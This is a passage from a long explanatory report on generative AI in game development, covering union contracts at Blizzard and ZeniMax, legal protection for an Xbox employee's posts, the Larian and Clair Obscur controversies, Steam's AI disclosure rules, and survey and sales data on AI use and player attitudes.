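Because of the word "materially," Blizzard's managers could argue that a tool that suggests the next line of code is too minor to count, whereas at ZeniMax a possible effect on the work is enough. ZeniMax's testers, however, have no clause specifically about human review. Blizzard's workers could reasonably cite theirs to object to vibe coding, though the company could answer that a quick look at the finished product was "appropriate" review.

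The union, CWA, describes the Blizzard contract more broadly, saying that Blizzard must now "discuss, evaluate, and bargain over the usage" of AI. A duty to bargain over usage might let workers contest whether Blizzard uses a tool at all. Valentine's account, which follows the article's wording more closely, supports only a duty to bargain over the tool's effects.

Neither contract is known to guarantee training in AI. ZeniMax's testers can spend up to four paid hours a month on learning they have planned with a supervisor, if the supervisor approves. They can also raise questions about training with a joint committee of staff and managers, which meets every three months and cannot bargain.

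If AI does replace people at Blizzard, the contract's layoff terms may matter more than its AI article. Valentine reports 60 days' notice or pay instead, a week of severance for every six months of service, and 14 months in which laid-off workers have a right to be recalled. An artist with six years at the company would get at least twelve weeks' severance. Workers can claim all this without proving that AI took their jobs, which would have been hard for the former level designers at King to prove.

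The contract took about two years to negotiate, and accounts of the talks differ. Paul Cox, who works on *World of Warcraft*, told Tolbert (2026), in *'It is a really good time to be at Blizzard'*, that several expected fights never happened and that changes of negotiator had delayed the talks by nearly a year. Mahreen Fatima, a *Diablo* artist, said the company had "dragged its feet", as quoted by Grayson (2026) in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*. AI changes a lot in two years. A list of approved tools would have been out of date before anyone signed it, so a duty to bargain again over each important tool was probably the better demand.

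### Introducing a tool, step by step

Suppose that a ZeniMax studio wants an AI tool that plays through levels overnight and writes bug reports, and plans to switch it on on 1 March 2027. Under the testers' contract, it would go like this:

1. Management chooses the tool. It does not need the union's permission.
2. By 15 February, management notifies the union. Article 15 sets no deadline, but Article 2 requires at least 14 days' notice of changes to established practices that affect people's jobs.
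3. The union asks to bargain. If it doesn't ask, the studio can go ahead on 1 March.
4. The two sides negotiate over the effects. The union might ask that a tester confirm each bug before it goes to a programmer, that the tool's tally play no part in anyone's performance review, and that testers get paid time to learn the tool.
5. If they agree, they write the terms down and the studio introduces the tool on those terms.

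Management could refuse every request in the fourth step. The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, requires both sides to bargain in good faith, but under section 8(d) neither has to agree to a proposal or make a concession. If they reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally act on its last offer. The testers can't strike over a refusal, because they agreed not to strike while the contract is in force.

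But if the studio switches the tool on without telling anyone, the union has 30 days to file a grievance, a formal complaint that the company broke the contract. The complaint goes to the tester's manager, then to the head of the department, then to the company's labour relations staff. If they don't resolve it, the union can take it to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides.

This could be very slow. If everyone used all the time allowed, the three internal stages would take 24 weeks. The union would then have 60 days to ask for arbitration, and the hearing could be six months after that. Including the original 30 days, almost 15 months could pass between the tool's first night of use and the hearing, and the studio may well have replaced the tool by then. The two sides can agree to skip stages, and the union can move to the next stage whenever the company misses a deadline.

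The arbitrator could find that ZeniMax should have given notice and bargained, but could not add a new rule to the contract, such as a ban on AI testing. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration case against managers who had introduced AI tools without following the negotiated safeguards, according to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*.

Under the contract terms on AI, a studio could notify the union, bargain over every effect and ship a game full of AI-made assets without telling buyers.

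### What workers report about AI in the studios

The contracts are modest evidence that Microsoft's studios use AI. Negotiators rarely spend time on tools nobody expects to see, and Blizzard's clause on "AI-assisted workflows" reads as though some already exist. But the clause could also be preparation for future use. Tolbert wrote that "nothing is clear right now" about AI in Blizzard's future games, and that workers and managers would negotiate over any use of it.

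In survey findings the union published in August 2026, only 27% of respondents at Microsoft's studios reported a high level of influence over how they used generative AI in their work, compared with 42% at other studios (CWA, 2026). Across all the studios, people who felt they had more say over AI and over their work generally also reported less burnout and more job satisfaction. This is only a correlation, and having a good manager might explain all three.

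A worker might have little influence because a manager insists on a chatbot, because the company has approved only one tool, or because it has forbidden the tool they wanted. The figure therefore doesn't show that workers are pressured to use AI, but it does count against the idea that using AI at Xbox is simply a personal choice. It comes from a union that was negotiating a contract with Microsoft at the time and had an obvious interest in publicising it.

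Matt Booty gave a different account in February, saying "We've got no pressure from Microsoft", as quoted by PC Gamer. His statement and the survey can both be accurate, since managers inside a studio may set their own rules, as WIRED's anonymous source alleged happened at Activision. That allegation is still the most specific claim of pressure, and it is more than two years old.

The workers who have spoken under their own names have mostly talked about what AI might do to their jobs. In GamesBeat's *Xbox's pending massive layoffs*, a union member named Goin said their systems were so old and finicky that AI would probably never do "the vast majority of my job", but was less sure about other disciplines. More than 70% of all the survey's respondents said they were "extremely concerned" about AI stealing intellectual property and about its effect on the environment, according to CWA. If opinion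 at Xbox is similar, Stirrup's "hundreds" had good reason to worry about what their colleagues would think.

### The risk of being fired

Stirrup was right that he could lose his job over the posts. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. Washington State, where Xbox has its headquarters, follows this rule. The constitutional right to free speech would not have helped him, because it restrains the government, not private companies.

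Microsoft also has a published code of conduct, the Trust Code, which asks employees to protect confidential information and lets only authorized people speak for the company. Microsoft could have argued that the strategist was speaking for the company when he said "We're using AI." After Booty's public remarks in February, it would have been harder to argue that the strategist had revealed confidential information.

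A tester at ZeniMax who wrote the same words would have more protection. The company needs "just cause", meaning a fair and provable reason, to discipline or dismiss a tester who has worked there for more than 120 days. The tester could take the case to an arbitrator, who would normally ask whether the company had a clear rule, whether the tester broke it, and whether dismissal was too harsh. Blizzard's contract also requires just cause.

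### Acting together

Employees have some legal protection even if they don't have a union contract or belong to a union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives them the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with that right. In practice, this means a company can't legally punish employees for discussing their pay and working conditions with each other or, in many cases, with the public. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law, can order a company to rehire someone it fired illegally and pay their lost wages. The employee has six months to file a charge.

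The Board has dealt with Microsoft's game studios before. Over a year before Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard, Fortune (2022) reported that US labour officials had found that the company illegally threatened staff. In 2025, CWA filed a charge that Activision had disciplined an employee at Raven Software, one of the *Call of Duty* studios, for communicating about bargaining. Aftermath reported that the charge appears to have been withdrawn a couple of months later, so it doesn't show that Activision broke the law.

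Section 7 clearly protects the press call that unionised Xbox workers held in June 2026, because they spoke as a group and criticised layoffs that threatened their own jobs.

Stirrup posted alone, but the Board has long treated one person's words as concerted if the person is trying to start group action or raising a complaint that colleagues share. His post about taking the hit so that "hundreds at Xbox" could stop pretending fits this test best, because he was appealing on behalf of other employees. Whether people can be open about the tools they use is also arguably a working condition. His case would be much stronger if some of those employees had asked him to speak up, but he is not known to have written that any did.

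The other posts have a much weaker claim to protection. Stirrup's claim that gaming is slow to adopt AI because of "negative sentiment" among users is a view about business strategy, and telling developers who refuse AI to leave the business is close to the opposite of mutual aid. Employees can also lose protection when they attack the company's product without connecting the attack to a labour dispute. The Supreme Court decided this in 1953, in a case about television technicians whose leaflets called their station's programmes second-rate but did not mention their dispute with it. Stirrup probably wouldn't have lost protection on this ground, because he was promoting Xbox's use of AI rather than criticising its games, but he would have had difficulty getting protection for these posts in the first place.

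Even if one post was protected, Microsoft could have argued that it was firing him for a different one. The Board would then have asked whether the company would have fired him without the protected post.

All of this assumes that the law covered Stirrup. Section 2(11) excludes supervisors, people with the authority to use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend those actions. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make company policy and put it into effect. The word "manager" in Stirrup's title doesn't settle whether either exclusion applies, because the Board looks at what a person does. Many people with that title at large technology companies manage projects and have nobody reporting to them.

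### Whistleblower laws

Stirrup presented himself as revealing "the truth that nobody wants you to know", but posting on X is not enough to qualify for whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 or the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of securities rules. Dodd-Frank's protections are stronger, but they apply only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

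Stirrup's larger problem is that he did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Using AI to write code or summarise a report is generally legal. A whistleblower case would need, for example, evidence that Xbox had lied to investors about its use of AI. State courts can also protect people whose dismissal violates a clear public policy, but Washington's courts mostly reserve this protection for cases such as reporting misconduct or refusing to do something illegal. It would be hard to argue that Stirrup's posts qualify.

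### What nobody outside Microsoft knows

Since there is no report that Microsoft dismissed Stirrup, no court or agency has had to decide any of this. The answer would depend on several facts that are not public:

- Whether anyone reported to him, and what he could decide about their work. Real authority over other employees would end his claim under section 7.
- What happened to his plans. A strategist who writes proposals for executives to accept or reject is probably an ordinary employee, but one whose plans routinely become Xbox policy may be managerial.
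- Whether he had spoken to colleagues about hiding their AI use before he posted.
- The terms on which he came back after the layoff of July 2025. Independent contractors have no protection under section 7.
- Where he worked. California bars employers from punishing staff who disclose information about working conditions, though not trade secrets, and this doesn't depend on acting as a group. Washington's closest equivalent mainly protects people who talk about illegal conduct such as harassment or wage violations.

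## Larian, Sandfall and Steam's disclosure rule

Ten months before Stirrup's posts, two of the industry's best-liked studios acknowledged using generative AI in the early stages of their work. Larian, the Belgian maker of *Baldur's Gate 3*, volunteered this in an interview. Sandfall, the French maker of *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, lost two prizes over its use of AI. Both were much more specific than Stirrup about what they had done.

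### Larian and *Divinity*

Larian announced *Divinity*, its next role-playing game, in December 2025. On 16 December Bloomberg published an interview with Swen Vincke, who runs the studio. Gaming Instincts repeats Bloomberg's report that developers used generative AI to help them try out ideas, fill in PowerPoint slides, write placeholder text and "develop concept art". Concept art is the drawings that settle how characters and places should look before anyone builds them. Vincke said that nothing made by AI would appear in the finished game, and that the technology had not brought big gains in efficiency.

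Gamepressure's *Larian Studios CEO explains generative AI use in development of Divinity* pointed out that no parent company was pushing the tools on Larian. But Vincke wanted to make *Divinity* in three or four years instead of six, so he had a reason to try anything that might save time.

Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made* appeared the same day and added "[Citation needed]" to Vincke's remark that everyone at the company was "more or less OK with the way we're using it". The criticism was fair, since an artist who hated the tools might not have told him.

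Most of the trouble was over concept art. Vincke denied that Larian was "pushing hard" for AI or replacing concept artists with it, in a sweary reply on X that Nintendo Wire (2025) reproduced. "Pushing hard" was Bloomberg's phrase. He said he had told the interviewer that the studio used AI "to explore things". Outlook Respawn reported that Larian employed 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. TweakTown's *Larian boss Swen Vincke responds to gen AI controversy* reported that Vincke also told IGN the studio would not "trim down teams and replace them with AI".

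Vincke's distinction between exploring references and developing concept art is real. Concept artists usually collect photographs and other people's paintings before they draw anything, and if a few of those pictures come from a generator, the artist still draws every line of the result. The hiring figures are also a reasonably good response to the worry about jobs. They are no response to artists who object that their work went into the generator without permission, because that objection applies however early someone uses the generated picture.

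Vincke announced a stricter policy while answering questions from the public on Reddit on 9 January 2026. "There is not going to be any GenAI art in Divinity", he wrote, and Larian would stop using the tools even for developing concept art, so that "there can be no discussion about the origin of the art". Windows Central's *Larian CEO Swen Vincke says it isn't using generative AI for Divinity* quotes the answer at length. The ban also covers writing, according to FRVR's *Baldur’s Gate 3 devs will now “refrain from using GenAI”* (2026). *Larian will not use AI for Divinity concept art* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that other departments could keep experimenting, using only data that Larian owns. Larian's contracts with actors also forbid training AI voices on their performances, according to Outlook Respawn's *Baldur's Gate 3 devs ban generative AI assets in new Divinity game*.

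Vincke gave up the old practice because he could not explain it without starting an argument, but he did not concede that it was wrong. Larian probably lost little by dropping it, since it had brought little efficiency. A complete ban is also easier to explain than limited use, though outsiders can't check either.

Larian does not appear to have changed the policy since. Vincke said in November 2026 that *Divinity* still needed "a lot of work" (GamesRadar+, *Baldur's Gate 3 boss says there's still "a lot of work"*). By 3 December he had said that its branching story would make *Baldur's Gate 3* look linear (Wolens, 2026, *Divinity's choices make Baldur's Gate 3 'look like it was a linear game'*).

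### The prizes withdrawn from *Clair Obscur*

*Clair Obscur*, a role-playing game released in April 2025, won nine prizes at The Game Awards that December, as Crecente (2025) reported in *Clair Obscur takes home 9 Game Awards including Game of the Year*. A week later, on 18 December, it won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the much smaller Indie Game Awards, whose organisers took both prizes back within two days.

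Soap Central's *Which games replaced Clair Obscur* reports that the Indie Game Awards required developers to confirm that they had used no generative AI at any stage of development. Sandfall's representatives agreed to this when they submitted the game. According to the awards' explanation, quoted in Tech Edition's *Indie Game Awards withdraws Clair Obscur honours over generative AI use*, the studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used AI art in production. The prizes went instead to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

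The AI art that reached players was minor. According to The A.V. Club, screenshots from around the game's launch show a pillar covered in posters with generated text and images, which Sandfall quietly replaced in a patch soon afterwards. Sandfall told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that a few of its staff had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make placeholder textures. The studio said it had always meant to replace the textures but its testers missed some, and that the correct versions were in place within five days of release.

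Outlook Respawn's *Indie Game Awards Disqualify Clair Obscur Over AI Use* (2025) noted that the decision to withdraw the prizes stood even though a patch had removed the images. The rule required this because Sandfall had broken its "any stage" condition in 2022, when someone generated the textures. The game would have been just as ineligible if the testers had caught every poster, but nobody outside the studio would have known.

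Sandfall had also confirmed something untrue. GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur* described Sandfall's representative as not having been entirely honest, but the error may have been innocent. Whoever filled in the form had to vouch for everything every colleague had tried over several years, including an experiment the studio had abandoned, and many honest people would get that wrong.

The retraction did *Clair Obscur* little lasting damage. In February 2026 the Academy of Interactive Arts and Sciences, an American industry body, named it Game of the Year at the D.I.C.E. Awards. The academy also gave it the prize for art direction, two months after a scandal about AI art. The game won five D.I.C.E. awards in all (Crecente, *Clair Obscur*, 2026).

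### What Steam requires

Valve, which owns Steam, asks less of developers than the Indie Game Awards did. Before release, a developer fills in a survey about the game's contents, and Valve's reviewers compare the answers with the game and its store page. Valve's *Content Survey* describes this procedure and divides AI content into two kinds.

Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with AI before release. The developer promises that this content is legal and infringes nobody's rights, and that the game matches its marketing. Valve then reviews the content like any other. Live-generated content is anything AI produces while somebody is playing. Because Valve cannot review this content beforehand, the developer must also describe the guardrails that will stop the AI from producing illegal material. Valve refuses to sell games that generate adult sexual content live.

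The rule originally covered much more than art. Valve's definition of pre-generated content listed "art/code/sound/etc", so a developer who read it literally had to declare a coding assistant. In January 2026 Simon Carless, who writes the industry newsletter GameDiscoverCo, noticed that Valve had rewritten the form. According to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, the form no longer focused on "efficiency gains" from AI tools. It now concerned content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, story and translation. Pictures on the store page also count. In March, Valve's public documentation still listed code.

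Under Steam's current form, developers don't have to disclose code written with an AI assistant, such as the code for a door that opens when the player comes near. tbreak's *Steam updates AI disclosure policy* lists coding assistants among the exempt tools. The same seems to hold if an agent wrote the entire program, because players don't look at code. Stirrup could presumably sell his vibe-coded game on Steam without a notice, provided people had made its pictures, sounds and text.

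If an artist generates a placeholder poster with AI and paints a replacement before release, the developer has nothing to declare, unless the AI version reached the public in a demo or a screenshot. But if the artist replaces nineteen posters and forgets the twentieth, the game has shipped with AI content, and the answer "no" is false even if the mistake was honest. This is roughly what happened to Sandfall.

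Crystal Dynamics may have been trying to avoid that trap with its remake of *Tomb Raider*. The studio put a notice on the game's Steam page about temporary AI content and insisted that everything in the final version would be "human-crafted", but there was an uproar anyway. The technology blog Techdirt, in *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, could not see why the studio had posted a notice that Steam's form did not require. A cautious developer who has read about *Clair Obscur* might disclose its placeholders as a precaution, but this case suggests that disclosure can also provoke a backlash.

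In the last example, an AI voice speaks a guard's lines in the released game. The developer must declare the voice as pre-generated content, even if a person wrote every line and an actor was paid for the use of the voice. If AI also generates the guard's replies during play, as it did for *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader, the content is live-generated and the developer has to explain the guardrails.

The form is therefore much more useful to players who dislike AI art and voices than to players who worry about jobs. A studio could replace half its programmers with AI agents without posting a notice, even though a hobbyist must post one for a single generated texture. Larian's uses of AI in December 2025, as Vincke described them, would not have required a notice under the form Valve introduced a month later.

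Valve also depends heavily on developers' honesty, because its reviewers often can't tell how a game was made. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, Sulka Haro, a game developer who publishes as fragwyz, used archived store pages to find out when AI notices first appeared. Among games with AI notices and significant revenue, 22% had added the notice after release, one of them 20 months later. Activision also added its notice to *Call of Duty* months after release.

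Checking has probably become harder since. Developers released a record 5,253 games on Steam in November 2026, and 2,790 of them carried an AI notice, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Valve's reviews were taking 12 business days by the start of that month (Kerr, *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*, 2026). Valve later cancelled the Next Fest planned for February 2027.

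### Tim Sweeney's objection

Tim Sweeney of Epic Games opposes the notices. In November 2025 he agreed with a post on X by the cinematographer Matt Workman, who had said that digital shops should drop them. Sweeney thought such labels suited art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and marketplaces where buyers need to know who owns the rights. He wrote that the labels made "no sense for game stores" because developers would soon use AI in almost every game (Tom's Hardware, *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney thinks game stores shouldn't bother*). When players mocked him, he suggested that developers might as well disclose their brand of shampoo (Futurism, *Not Very Epic*).

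By June 2026 Sweeney had a different complaint. He called the notice a "Scarlet Letter" and said that a "hater community" was using it to try to kill games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Epic boss Tim Sweeney blasts Steam for putting AI tags on games*. In October, about a week after Stirrup deleted his account, Sweeney wrote that Valve was "forcing developers to write a political statement". *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant* (Velasco, 2026) pointed out that Epic was adding more AI tools to the next version of Unreal Engine. Epic also runs a shop that competes with Steam, so Sweeney is not a neutral party, though that doesn't make him wrong.

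Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve, answered the 2025 argument against the notice by saying that dropping it would be like selling food without a list of ingredients, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients list"*. The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell, who work elsewhere, also think players should be told, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In a GamesIndustry.biz survey that Chen (2026) cites in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure, though close to half disagreed with Valve about which uses should require it.

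Food is a better comparison than shampoo, because an AI voice ends up in the game and a developer's shampoo doesn't. But a food label lists ingredients in order of quantity, while many Steam notices are closer to a "may contain nuts" warning. Haro found that big publishers often wrote only that generative AI "may have been used".

Sweeney's claim that the notice tells buyers nothing useful is hard to reconcile with his claim that it loses developers many sales. He could explain the lost sales by blaming a small, hostile minority, and there is some evidence for one. Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game* reports a GameDiscoverCo survey in which 31% of Steam users reacted badly to AI notices but only 8% said they would never buy a game with one. Still, most of that 8% are presumably ordinary customers who buy something else.

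His forecast that AI would be involved in nearly everything looks more accurate than it did a year ago, now that over half of new releases carry the notice. Valve's exemption for efficiency tools partly addresses it, because buyers can still learn something about a game's art from the notice even if every programmer uses an AI assistant.

Sweeney and Stirrup are both enthusiastic about AI, but Stirrup wanted openness about its use, which Sweeney thinks hurts developers. The sales figures support Sweeney's view more than Stirrup's.

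### Whether studios that refuse AI fail

Stirrup expected studios that refuse AI to fail. On average, games without an AI notice sell better than games with one, which suggests that doing without AI is not yet a serious handicap.

Ross Burton, an analyst at Game Oracle, compared 9,879 paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% carried the notice. He used reviews as a proxy for sales because Steam doesn't publish sales figures. Games with the notice averaged four reviews in their first month and the others averaged seven, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. After adjusting for publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, Burton found that games with the notice had about 53% fewer reviews. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported that the gap was wider for accomplished developers.

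Haro's figures, which cover all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026, are consistent with this. A game with the notice was about 55% as likely as one without it to reach 100 reviews, which Haro equates with roughly 3,000 sales. The ratio had not improved in two years.

GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* took Haro's work to mean that games with AI are just as likely to fail as games without it. This is nearly true, but it hides a difference in how often they succeed. If 20 in every 100 games without AI reached that level, 11 in every 100 with AI would. The failure rates would then be similar, at 80% and 89%, although games without AI would succeed almost twice as often.

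Burton attributes the gap to stigma. He calculates that an unmeasured factor could account for it instead only if that factor raised the odds of using AI 2.7 times and cut reviews by 22%. Lack of money might well do both, since a developer with no budget has good reason to generate the art and can't pay for advertising. Haro's comparison of the notices gives this some support. It found that 35% of the flops had a notice of a single short line, against 13% of the successes, which suggests that many of the flops were low-effort games. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from players avoiding AI rather than avoiding bad games.

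Neither study quite tests Stirrup's claim, because a studio that releases a game without a notice may still use AI. Its developers may have used a coding agent every day, which Valve exempts, or may have used AI art without disclosing it. The figures are decent evidence that studios don't need AI pictures and voices to sell games, but almost no evidence about code. A studio that refuses coding agents could be falling behind without any sign of it on Steam.

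A game that sells less can also make more profit if AI cuts its costs enough. Suppose that a studio spends $250,000 on a game and takes in $300,000, making $50,000. With 53% fewer sales it would take in only $141,000, but if AI had cut its costs to $80,000, it would make $61,000. Stirrup's argument was largely about saving time, so he would want to compare profits, but nobody has published the budgets needed to do that.

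Alinea Analytics, a market research firm quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, looked at 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released on Steam in one month. Only 17% had more than ten people playing at once. Stirrup was right that almost anyone can now build a game, but that makes it harder for any one game to get noticed.

Games have become hits both with and without AI. *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27* all carry the AI notice. Pocketpair, whose *Palworld* drew over 25 million players in its first month, makes a point of not using AI because, as one of the game's leads put it, "Gamers don't want it", though the studio did once release a party game built around an AI image generator. Raw Fury, the publisher of *Blue Prince*, has said publicly that the game's makers used no AI in eight years of work on it. *Hades II* and *Hollow Knight: Silksong* were both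 nominated at the Indie Game Awards under the no-AI rule, although Sandfall's case shows that a developer's confirmation that it used no AI may be unreliable.

One such hit disproves the claim that a studio can't succeed without AI, but it doesn't disprove a prediction that studios will need AI in the future. *Palworld* came out in January 2024, and most of the work on *Blue Prince* was done before AI tools were much good, so their makers gave up little by refusing the tools and had few rivals who used them well.

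Counting hits doesn't help much either. Haro estimates that the top 1% of games take about 94% of the revenue on Steam, and the top ten alone take 62%, so a few titles can make either side look right. Haro's census also contains about 9,400 games with the notice and 44,000 without, so the second group should have nearly five times as many hits even if AI made no difference. And studios that refused AI and then closed are missing from everybody's list of examples, because few of them would have publicly blamed that refusal.

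A fairer test would compare the costs and sales of studios with similar sizes and track records, according to whether they refuse AI and for what kinds of work. It would take years, because a studio that started a big game in October 2026 and kept AI out of it might not have anything to sell until 2031.

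## How common AI use is, and what admitting it does to trust

Stirrup called gaming the only industry pretending not to use AI. Surveys of game workers give some idea of how many use it and how many keep quiet about it, and surveys of other workers help show whether gaming is the only industry where this happens. Researchers have also run experiments on whether a company is wise to pretend.

### How many game workers use AI

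The most quoted figures come from the Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry gathering in San Francisco, which surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). When asked "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?", 36% said yes. When asked what impact generative AI was having on the industry, 52% said negative and 7% said positive. EconoTimes' *Xbox Manager Says Hundreds of Employees Use AI Amid Developer Concern* (2026) cited these figures alongside Stirrup's posts and noted that they cover people who work in games, not the players whose reaction he thought companies feared.

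GDC gives a margin of error of 3 points, but that covers only random sampling error, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Fifty-four percent of respondents lived in the United States, and GDC acknowledges that they are far from representative of the industry worldwide. It also redesigned the survey that year and warns against comparing it with earlier ones. Still, the share with a negative view was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and the redesign probably can't explain a rise that large.

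The answers varied by job. Among people in business roles, 58% used AI, compared with 30% of people at game studios. Upper management used it more than junior staff (47% to 29%). Hostility was highest among visual and technical artists (64%), designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%), while executives were much more likely than average to call the impact positive. Stirrup was a business strategist, so he worked in the part of the industry where AI use is most common, and "We're using AI" would have seemed truer to him than to an artist.

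GDC also asked the AI users what they used it for. Research or brainstorming was the most common use, at 81%, followed by chores such as email and help with code, at 47% each. Another 19% generated assets, and 5% used it in features that players encounter. Among everyone surveyed, about 17% used AI for code. The uses that players hate most were quite rare, with about 7% of all respondents making assets with AI and 2% putting it in front of players.

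Stirrup's claim that "all companies" use AI is also hard to square with the 16% of respondents whose employers ban the tools outright, though people can still open ChatGPT on their phones despite a ban. Another 6% worked at companies that require employees to use AI. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

Use has risen a little since then. In November, Lane's *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (2026) covered a newer GDC survey. More than half of respondents again thought the technology was bad for the industry.

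### Why another report found 94%

On 20 October, the day after Stirrup deleted his account, Video Games Chronicle published *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026), which seems to vindicate him. The figure comes from a research firm's confidential interviews with 101 senior studio leaders.

The two figures can both be right, because one counts studios and the other counts people. A studio counts as using AI if anyone there does. Suppose that 30% of people at studios use it, as GDC found, and that they are spread randomly across studios. The probability that nobody in an eight-person studio uses it is then 0.7^8, or about 6%, so 94% of such studios would have at least one user. In reality, users are more clustered, since some studios ban the tools and others insist on them, which would lower that share. But most studios with senior leaders to interview probably have more than eight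 people, which would raise it.

The 94% figure also depends on who was interviewed. A studio head knows about trials and software licences that an animator may never hear of, and managers also seem to use AI more themselves, judging by GDC's figures. The leaders were promised confidentiality, so they had much less reason to play AI down. Even so, more than half of them said that AI was not deeply embedded in production. So 94% of studios could use AI even if most people in the industry don't, and even if AI does little of the central work at many studios.

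Of GDC's respondents, 52% said that their company or department used AI, 35% said it didn't, and 13% didn't know. GDC reports that 35% of the people who didn't use AI themselves said their company did, which accounts for about 22 of the 52 percentage points. If the same people answered both questions, the other 30 points must come from AI users, who made up 36% of the sample. So nearly a fifth of the people who used AI for work did not say that their company or department used it. Some of them were presumably freelancers or out of a job, but others may have been using it privately.

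A few respondents admitted as much. A game designer in California wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash". A marketing manager in Canada admitted being "outspokenly against AI" while trying out ideas on ChatGPT. Stirrup said he was speaking for people like these. It would be surprising if Xbox had none, but the survey can't show whether it has hundreds.

### Hidden use in other industries

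Stirrup's employer, Microsoft, had published evidence against the word "only". In 2024 Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for their *Work Trend Index*. Of those who used AI at work, 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and a similar share worried that using it for those tasks made them look replaceable. A year later the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

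Many academics also use AI, but few declare it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) attributes this to a publishing system in which journals demand disclosure and readers then think less of the authors who comply. Some researchers are strategically vague. Others come to think of the AI's early contribution as scaffolding they later replaced, much as game studios describe placeholders.

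Stirrup's complaint that gaming was going slowly holds up better. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) cites surveys in which 20% to 40% of Americans regularly used AI at work. An article on the research from the University of Arizona, where both are professors, mentions a global survey of 13,000 people, about half of whom had used AI at work. GDC's 36% looks ordinary beside these figures, but a fairer comparison is with other people who work at computers all day. In late 2025 Gallup found that 76% of American employees in technology used AI at work at least a few times a year, against 33% in retail, which is much closer to the figure for game workers.

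He blamed the slowness on players' negative sentiment. The GDC survey suggests that the workers' own sentiment has a lot to do with it. More than 1,600 of them explained in writing how they decide whether to use AI, and about 30% of the answers opposed using it for anything, mostly because of where the training data came from, the energy it consumes and the threat to jobs. (GDC sorted the answers with an AI tool.)

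Some of the industry's leaders were willing to talk about AI. In November 2025 Junghun Lee, the chief executive of Nexon, said people should assume that every game company was using it. Stirrup made almost the same claim eleven months later. Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, had declared itself an "AI first" company in October 2025. Nexon owns the developer of *Arc Raiders*, a hit shooter that used AI-generated voices. That developer openly discussed the reaction in Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026), calling the backlash "sensational". Small developers routinely disclose their AI use, if only because Valve requires them to. In one week of June 2026, 120 of the 300 or so new games on Steam had an AI notice, according to PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*.

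Workers in many industries hide their use of AI, while many game companies don't. Even so, gaming may be unusual in how angry its customers get about it.

### How many players object

Estimates of how many players object to AI range from 10% to 85%, depending on whose survey you read.

The highest figure comes from Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies what motivates gamers. Between October and December 2025, it invited people who had just read their results from its personality test for gamers to answer more questions, and 1,799 did. Of these, 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. The company said it had rarely seen such a lopsided result. By comparison, games built on blockchain, the technology behind NFTs, drew a negative response from 79% in 2024.

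Teenagers were the most hostile. Only 3% of players aged 13 to 17 had a positive view, compared with 22% of those aged 45 and over. Women and non-binary players were more negative than men. Players objected most to AI art, music and writing. They were more open to AI adjusting a game's difficulty to suit the player, but about half still disliked that and only 26% liked it. Opinion also seems to have worsened quickly. In 2024, 46% disliked the idea of AI-generated quests and dialogue. A year later, 77% disliked AI quests and 83% disliked AI dialogue, though the earlier survey covered both in one question.

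GameDiscoverCo's July 2026 survey of 3,800 Steam users found far less hostility. 3DM's *调查称玩家对游戏AI内容矛盾！90％会看有没有 70％会接受* (2026) reports that 23.4% had no problem at all with AI in games, 19.6% found it acceptable, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% didn't much like it, and 8.1% would never consider playing a game that used it. In the same survey, 44.4% said they looked carefully at whether a game used AI, and 10.9% said they never looked.

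The lowest figure comes from the consulting firm BCG (2025), which surveyed about 3,000 gamers. Only 10% of adults had a negative view of AI-generated art and animation, which met the most resistance, and 5% had a negative view of AI characters and dialogue. BCG concludes that players are "generally not concerned".

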